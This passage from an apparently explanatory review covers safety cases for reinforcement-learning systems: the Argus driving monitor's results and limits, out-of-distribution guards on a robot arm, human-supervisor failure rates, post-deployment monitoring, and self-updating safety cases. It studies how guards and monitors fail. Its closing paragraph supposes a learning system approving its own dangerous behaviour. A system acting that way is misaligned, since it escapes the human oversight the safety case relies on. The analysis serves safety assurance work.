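| VAD: the same | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |
| TCP: collisions per kilometre | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD: the same | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD: the same | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus roughly halved the collision rate, a large improvement but far from what a safety case would need. No planner completed any of the 20 longer routes without a violation, with or without Argus.

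Wang and colleagues give a formal argument that Argus keeps the car safe "given accurate perception and dynamics". But perfect perception reduced the remaining collisions by only 3–20%, so most of them must have had other causes. The monitor assumes, for example, that pedestrians keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. The argument about the fallback also covers only collisions with whatever is in front of the car, not with a vehicle that hits it from the side.

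Detection may be slower on a real road than in simulation, because simulators often pause the simulated world while the software runs its calculations. The monitor takes about 365 milliseconds per check, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 7 metres. UniAD takes about 535 milliseconds to produce each plan. If the monitor checked one plan at a time, the fourth warning would come at least 1.6 seconds after the first, and the car would travel another 32 metres in that time.

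The fallback's speed formula also uses a braking deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 10 metres, but at a more realistic 8 metres per second squared it needs 25 metres. Anyone planning to use Argus in a real car would first have to replace this setting and repeat the tests.

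The timing of a takeover also affects success. On ten routes with UniAD, a version of Argus that took over after one warning succeeded 30% of the time. Waiting for four warnings out of five raised this to 60%, but waiting for eight out of ten cut it to 20%. The researchers tuned these settings on examples from the same benchmark, so they may work less well elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues report that Argus took over before 94% of violations and that 64% of its takeovers were necessary, meaning that a violation followed within 3 seconds. This definition makes sense for a monitor that only watches. But if Argus was in control during these tests, a takeover that prevented a crash would count as unnecessary, because no violation followed. It would be better to replay each situation without the takeover and check whether the car crashes.

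Argus's fallback is also no longer very simple. It plans detours and chooses which road users to slow down for, so it needs a substantial safety argument of its own. With the fallback reduced to a basic rule for following the car in front, UniAD had 12.3 collisions per kilometre on the ten routes, compared with none with the full version.

### Recognising unfamiliar states

Some guards check for unfamiliar situations instead of predicting collisions. If the current state doesn't resemble the training data, the guard treats the policy as unreliable. This seems useful when engineers can't list every danger, but the guard may flag harmless states and miss dangerous ones that resemble the training data.

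*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The RL policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. The researchers then changed the task in five ways that the policy had never encountered, and ran each version 100 times. They counted a run as dangerous if the arm dropped the object on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

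Of the three detectors compared, one measured how far each state was from the nearest state in the training data, another predicted a sequence of states, and the third predicted the next state from the current state and action. A large prediction error suggested that something had changed.

All three detectors did well on the usual measure, which is how often a detector gives a time step from a changed run a higher score than one from an ordinary run. They averaged 89–90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

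But a guard must raise the alarm while there is still time to act. For each dangerous run, the researchers went back step by step to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented the drop. These are the results for the detector that predicted the next state, which did best on average:

| Change | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Preventable by freezing the arm | Alarm in time | False alarm rate |
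|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The detector flagged nearly all the dangerous runs with the large box, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. It detected the large box, but not whether the arm was about to drop it. With the heavy box, it flagged fewer than half of the dangerous runs in time, perhaps because the change became apparent only once the arm began to lift.

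A guard's benefit also depends on its fallback. In the moving box example, even a perfect detector could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous runs by freezing the arm. To prevent the others, the engineers would need a better fallback, such as lowering the box gently.

Ordinary runs can trigger false alarms as well. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary time steps would look unfamiliar. If the steps were independent, a run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice alarms tend to cluster, so the chance would probably be lower, but a low error rate per step can still cause frequent interruptions.

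Haider and colleagues conclude that the method is too prone to false alarms to show whether a situation is dangerous. They want a safety case to explain what kinds of unfamiliar situation could occur, and to show that the detector finds them and that the detector and fallback together reduce failures. Newer detectors don't necessarily solve the problem. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a detector that compares how likely a change of state is with how likely its reverse is, and found it no better than using the forward prediction alone.

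### How often does a human supervisor fail?

A safety case can treat a human supervisor as another barrier, with a probability of failure. For a system with both a guard and a supervisor, the accident rate is

$$\text{dangerous proposals per hour} \times P(\text{guard misses}) \times P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{guard misses})$$

The last term matters because the supervisor sees only the cases that the guard missed. Suppose the policy makes one dangerous proposal every 100 hours, the guard misses 1% of them, and the supervisor misses 10% of all dangerous proposals. If the guard's and supervisor's errors are independent, there is one accident every 100,000 hours. But if both rely on the same faulty sensor, the supervisor may miss half of what the guard misses, which would make accidents five times as frequent.

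The supervisor also needs time to understand the situation. Some self-driving systems let drivers stop watching the road but require them to take over when asked. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt this is practical, because the car can't look far enough ahead to warn the driver in time. If a driver needed 10 seconds to understand the situation, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to recognise the problem 300 metres ahead.

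False alarms make supervision worse because they can train people to ignore warnings. If a real danger occurs once every 1,000 hours and a false alarm every 10 hours, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

The simulated ward study probably overstates how well doctors catch unsafe sepsis advice, because such advice was unusually common in it. A hospital needs to know how often its own staff catch unsafe advice when it is rare and they have their usual workload and equipment. To measure this, it could occasionally insert a fictitious unsafe recommendation, with a safeguard to ensure that it never reached a patient. Airports similarly test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

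The hospital would need 29 independent tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 10% of unsafe recommendations. The tests should cover different doctors, shifts and kinds of error, because 29 tests of one alert doctor reveal little about how a tired colleague would perform. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject good recommendations.

### What to monitor after deployment

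A log should record what led up to each failure. If a car brakes hard and is hit from behind, the braking may have been the right response to a bad lane change 8 seconds earlier, in which case engineers who saw only the braking would fix the wrong thing. Imrie and colleagues therefore suggest analysis methods that cover longer periods. The log should also include near misses and guard interventions, which are much more common than accidents.

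Other people may change their behaviour as they get used to the policy. If drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, more of them may cut in front of it. The car could then brake hard twice as often even though its policy hasn't changed. Engineers can detect this by counting how often people cut in and, separately, how often the car responds badly when they do. If people cut in more often, the operating domain has changed, and tests based on the old traffic are less relevant.

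After the policy is retrained, the evidence about how often the guard has to intervene no longer applies, though the evidence about the guard's brakes and sensors may. The new policy may also approach obstacles faster or from different angles, so engineers need to check that the guard was tested in those conditions.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, propose a way to update the probabilities in a safety case from operating data. Suppose the case assumes that a certain dangerous event happens on 10 flights in 10,000. In the next 1,000 flights, engineers would expect one. If they see no more than one, they leave the estimate alone. If they see four, the new estimate is

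$$\frac{10 + 4}{10{,}000 + 1{,}000} \approx 12.7 \text{ per } 10{,}000$$

They then recalculate the risk of an accident. If the risk exceeds the target, they stop operating the aircraft. If it has risen but is still below the target, they can improve the safeguards or accept the risk.

This method reacts slowly when the policy has changed. Four events in 1,000 flights is a rate of 40 per 10,000, and the chance of seeing four or more if the true rate were still 10 per 10,000 is only about 2%. But the old flights outnumber the new ones ten to one, so the estimate barely rises. If the developers retrained the policy before the last 1,000 flights, they should estimate the retrained policy's event rate separately.

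### Can a safety case update itself?

Some researchers want the argument itself to change during operation. In 2018, John Bragg of the missile manufacturer MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York considered RL systems that keep learning after deployment. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that a fixed safety case can't predict everything such a system will do. They propose a GSN argument with four sub-claims:

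- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its behaviour safely in response to what it learns.
- If it can't, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The last two claims are a version of the guard-and-fallback argument. Bragg and Habli add that the handover itself can be dangerous, so a car might need to keep control until it has slowed down enough for a human driver to take over. The second claim is the hardest to support, because every update creates a new policy that might behave dangerously somewhere. The paper leaves the evidence for all four claims to later work.

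Bragg and Habli want the system to find problems before an accident by monitoring "leading indicators", which are signs that it is moving towards danger. A rising number of guard interventions would be one. They also raise the possibility of the system writing and updating its own safety case, an idea they call "highly contentious".

Imrie and colleagues describe the proposal as high-level theory, in contrast to their own step-by-step method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies practical obstacles to continuously updated safety cases, including the volume of operating data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically and the lack of common standards. Denney and colleagues summarise an objection in principle, the traditional view that an argument which needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin with.

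That objection is too strong if engineers specified in the original argument what to monitor and when to stop. They might claim in a safety case that a car is safe as long as drivers cut in front of it at most five times per 1,000 miles. If the rate rises to ten, the claim no longer applies, but it wasn't wrong. The objection is much more convincing if the engineers rewrite the claim after each accident so that the car can keep driving.

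Denney and colleagues automate a smaller part of the process. Their software colours each claim green, orange or red as operating data arrive. Under its strict rule, a claim turns red if any of its sub-claims is red. Under a more permissive rule, one green sub-claim is enough to keep the claim from turning red. A guard-and-fallback argument needs the strict rule, because working brakes won't prevent a collision if the guard fails to detect the obstacle.

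Software of this kind can withdraw a claim without having to construct a new argument for continuing. If it withdraws a claim by mistake, a delivery robot stops for no reason. A learning system that mistakenly approved its own new behaviour would keep the robot moving, and the error that made the behaviour dangerous might also have made it look safe.
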